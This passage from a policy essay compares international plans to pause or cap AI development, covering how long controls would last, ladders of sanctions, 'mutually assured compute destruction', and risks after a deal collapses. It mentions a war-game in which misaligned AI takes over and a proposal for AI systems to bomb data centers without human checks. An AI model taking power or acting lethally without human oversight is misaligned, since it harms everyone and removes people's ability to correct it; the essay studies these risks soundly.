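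*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges some of this uncertainty. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The paper's author worries much more about hidden projects if the deal starts after AI has automated coding, but in the scenario it starts about a year before. The team is very confident that no hidden project would remain by 2040, but that confidence relies partly on lie detectors and on AI that can inspect secret sites without revealing what it sees, neither of which exists yet in the form the plan needs.

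### How long the controls are meant to last

The plans give very different answers, and some give none:

| Plan | Expected lifetime of the controls | What would end them |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | No end date; possibly decades | A solution to alignment and other conditions for lifting the halt; failure if a covert project or a country outside the agreement succeeds |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | Scientists learn to build transformative AI that stays under human control |
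| *Keep the Future Human* | No stated period | Something like provable guarantees of safety, before the cap could rise |
| Plan A | Until 2040 in the story | Confidence in alignment, or the collapse of the deal |
| Plan A*, the variant that limits chip supply | 15 to 30 years, in one commenter's estimate | No stated condition |

None of these plans includes a schedule of how far its cap would have to fall each year. Scher and colleagues come closest. They expect the cap will need lowering if research continues, but they don't estimate how many years their agreement would work.

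Plan A treats politics as a bigger risk than hidden projects. It reports one author's estimates of a 10% chance of a hidden project and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly weaker before 2040. If that second risk were the same every year from 2029, it would be about 6% a year, and a deal would have only about a 28% chance of lasting 20 years. A halt might do better or worse than Plan A, because it would ask governments to give up more but would leave them with less powerful AI to fight over. But ControlAI's 20-year halt would need a much more stable agreement than the one forecast in Plan A.

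## Preparing for open violation and the end of a deal

A government could abandon an AI agreement openly by expelling inspectors, starting a training run above the cap, or letting the agreement expire. MIRI proposes increasing pressure step by step until the forbidden project stops. The AI Futures Project proposes giving each side the means to destroy the other's new chips.

### MIRI's ladder of pressure

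Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the coalition would start by hunting for smugglers and denying chips to every country outside it, whether or not that country is building anything dangerous. If a country went ahead with a forbidden project, members would respond with sanctions, visa bans and other common forms of international pressure. If that failed, they would disrupt the project by whatever means they had.

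MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance and gives historical examples of enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. Kokotajlo made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, saying that a US-Soviet alliance was out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. MIRI prefers this comparison to the more common one to nonproliferation treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the others promised not to get any, whereas MIRI's agreement bars everyone from building superintelligence, and a violator endangers every member, including itself.

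However, the wartime allies were rivals again within a few years of Germany's defeat, and they had faced a visible enemy. Members of MIRI's coalition would have to stay just as determined for decades, against a danger that would never appear if the halt worked.

The ladder suits small and middle-sized countries, which depend on the coalition for chips, but it would work badly against the US or China. The violator would be half of the two-member council that had to respond, and sanctions would hurt both economies. Because the agreement leaves most chips where they are, the last step could mean one nuclear power attacking the other's territory. If either government stopped fearing superintelligence, the other might have to choose between going to war and racing to build it.

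### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project designed Plan A for the harder case, in which the US or China breaks the deal. Its safeguard, mutually assured compute destruction, borrows its name from the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Kokotajlo's reasoning in the 80,000 Hours interview goes as follows:

1. The chips that companies build during the deal would make a race after a breakdown much faster than a race without any deal.
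2. If the new chips disappeared when the deal ended, most of that extra speed would disappear too.
3. Governments can't rely on a rival to destroy its own chips, so each side needs the power to destroy the other's.
4. A government that uses this power has to expect to lose its own new chips in return. That price is too high for a quarrel over tariffs, but a government would pay it to stop a rival from disempowering it.
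5. Both sides know this, so neither uses its declared chips for anything that would frighten the other that badly.

Plan A includes two ways of destroying chips. Engineers could design new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code, and the US and China would each hold the codes for the other's chips. Governments might suspect a hidden flaw in such a switch, so the US would also build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips before surrendering them. He thinks these seizures would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centers in Northern Virginia, but concedes that they still could.

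Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though both have interests of their own. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers there, even if it made economic sense. Mowshowitz thinks they might if it did. If Canada refused, Kokotajlo would look for another host. He expects some countries to be eager, because a host could ask for part ownership and could destroy the chips on its soil. He also thinks it very plausible that talks would break down over who may destroy what.

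The two sides would have to destroy more than chips. Davidson points out in an essay for Forethought that a country with working chip factories could soon replace its data centers, and one with billions of robots could soon replace its factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special zones within the rival's reach. Once these make up most of the physical economy, a government that ended the deal in the prescribed way would lose most of its own economy.

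### Destruction by mistake

Friedman argues that exposed data centers could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some weapons would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. Data centers within a rival's reach lack this protection, so a government that expected to lose its own might strike or seize its rival's first, and a false alarm could lead to rapid destruction.

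A first strike is less of a worry if the codes work, because a country that had lost all its data centers could still withhold its codes, and the attacker would lose the use of its chips anyway. The greater temptation would be to start the forbidden training run before losing them. Davidson similarly warns that if one project could reach superintelligence within a week, anyone who suspected a rival of trying would want to go first.

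False alarms are harder to dismiss. Radar can detect a missile launch, but one reviewer of the scenario points out that a president would probably learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who disagreed about it. The reviewer adds that an unstable leader might destroy the chips for an unrelated reason, or that China might destroy them because the American economy depended on them more than its own did.

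Kokotajlo's closest reply is that destruction would cost too much for anyone to choose it lightly. He adds that everyone would have the same evidence, because companies would publish records of their research as they did it. He concedes that the danger would sometimes be ambiguous, and says that anyone who is very afraid of regulators mistakenly approving something dangerous should prefer a shutdown.

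Published records would help governments judge a project they could see, but would not help them identify a failed sensor or forged data. As a precaution, governments could first withhold the codes that chips need to run and send troops only later, since the chips could presumably be restarted if the alarm proved false.

A 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on the threat of sabotage without any treaty. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage its projects preventively, with methods ranging from secretly degrading training runs to bombing data centers. Proponents think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. This deterrent can't expire and doesn't depend on inspectors or on data centers in Mongolia. But without published research, governments would have to guess what their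 rivals were doing, and many of the targets would be on a nuclear power's home soil, so false alarms would probably be more common and more dangerous than under Plan A.

### Violations that nobody punishes

Davidson worries most that neither side would carry out the threat to destroy the other's data centers. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from launching its missiles, which is the result everyone wants. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a violation. If the US broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. The economic loss would be immediate and certain, while the danger from the American project would be a matter of opinion.

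A simple rule shows how the threat weakens over time. A government gains by destroying the chips only if

p × L > C

where p is the extra chance of catastrophe if the violator continues, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and C is the cost of losing its own data centers. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country everything. If losing the data centers would cost 10% of the economy in 2031, leaders should act on any risk above 10%. If it would cost 70% in 2037, they should act only on a risk above 70%. These percentages are invented, and leaders who valued their citizens' lives above the economy would act sooner. But Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would keep rising as the economy came to depend on AI, so the threat would be least believable when AI was closest to superintelligence.

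China would have another reason to hold back. Under Plan A, countries keep about as much compute as they had before the deal in cold storage, where their rivals can't destroy it. Davidson gives the shares:

| | US | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040, if nobody destroys anything | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Compute in cold storage, which would survive | 80% | 8% | 12% |

China would go from having more than half as much compute as the US to having a tenth as much, so punishing an American violation would put it further behind in the race that followed.

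Other countries would also have to respond quickly, because a violator could copy its model weights to a safe place, disable the switches and land troops to defend its data centers within days. Davidson suggests forbidding each country to have any military presence near its own foreign data centers. More participants would complicate the threat. If some of Europe's data centers were within China's reach and others within America's, the US couldn't stop a dangerous European project without China's help.

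Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours how such a failure might happen. After several years of the deal, a new president who strongly favors AI takes office, and American companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments doubt it, but not enough to wreck their own economies to stop it, so the US bets that they won't carry out their threats and goes ahead. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present course, because the world would have had years to study the safety arguments and, he reasons, governments would have acted if the risk had looked bad enough. That reasoning is doubtful, since governments might also fail to stop a grave risk because acting would do too much damage to their economies.

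Davidson's possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without asking a person. This would make the threat believable, but no person would check for false alarms.

### How such agreements end

Friedman reports that Plan A's authors put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. One of them gave a similar figure, 50%, for the period before 2040. If the risk were the same every year, the chance within the first four years would be about 23%.

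The nuclear treaties that Alexander cites weakened before they ended. Disputes over Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, three years before it expired on 5 February 2026. According to an Axios report in a Carnegie Endowment newsletter, as the treaty expired the US and Russia were close to agreeing to observe its limits anyway, but the draft still needed approval. The following month, the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) described the US administration as wanting a multilateral approach that included China.

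In 2019, the US withdrew from a 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. PBS reported that Russia then kept its own limits on the missiles until 2025. With both that treaty and the Iran deal, the president who withdrew had not signed the agreement.

Nuclear limits can therefore outlast a treaty for a while, partly because a few months of building missiles rarely gives either side a decisive advantage. People planning an AI deal can't count on that delay. Kokotajlo expects that if the two governments merely stopped sharing information, for instance during a war over Taiwan, each would fear that the other was racing and start racing too.

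His team has run about ten exercises in which the US and China start out wanting something like Plan A. These went much better on average than its other exercises, but roughly two ended in disaster after a change of government. In the one he describes in most detail, the players limited compute but couldn't see what the chips were doing. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research advanced little. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

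Friedman recommends withdrawal periods, concessions that governments can reverse, and domestic laws that survive a change of leaders. In an AI deal, a withdrawal period would help only if the chips stayed under inspection until the period ended. Otherwise, a country that gave six months' notice could build superintelligence within two months.

### Where the world would stand afterward

The plans would leave the world in very different positions if they failed early:

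| Plan that ends early | Chips in the world | Who knows the best methods | Who could race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Roughly the stock at signing, plus permitted production, minus worn-out chips | Mostly the companies that led before the halt | A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese |
| Plan A, new chips destroyed | The pre-deal stock, mostly American | Everyone, because companies published their research | Mainly American companies at first |
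| Plan A, new chips intact | About 100 times the 2030 stock in 2033, and 10,000 times in 2040 | Everyone | Companies in many countries |
| Plan A*, which limits chip supply | Somewhat more than the pre-deal stock | The leading developers, and anyone who copied them | The few companies with large data centers |

*A Narrow Path* would leave the world in much the same position as MIRI's halt, except that whichever country hosted GUARD, the joint laboratory, could seize its chips and models.

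Destroying the new chips under Plan A would not restore the world of 2029. During the deal, companies may study dangerous algorithms if they publish them, and the Consortium, the group of governments in the deal, decides which ones to ban. When the deal ended, a violator could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. China would also keep what it had learned, which Davidson expects to include how to make the most advanced chips.

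If the new chips survived, many more organizations could race. Public research and the spread of compute to other countries could leave dozens of laboratories near the frontier. Suppose each had an independent 2% chance a year of deciding to race. The chance that at least one would do so in a given year is about 6% with three laboratories and 45% with thirty. Kokotajlo wants many companies and countries at the frontier because they could keep a president or chief executive from using AI to seize power. That is a good reason to have many laboratories while the deal lasts, but each one is another possible violator.

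Davidson also fears that China would be much better placed to win a race after Plan A than before it, and that a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

Kokotajlo thinks that if a deal broke down and the new chips were destroyed, the world would be no worse off than if there had never been a deal, because scientists would understand AI better and more people would be prepared. Davidson shows that if the chips survive, whether the world ends up worse off depends on how dangerous the present course is. If a fast intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster hardly matters. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion,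 and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a failed Plan A could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.
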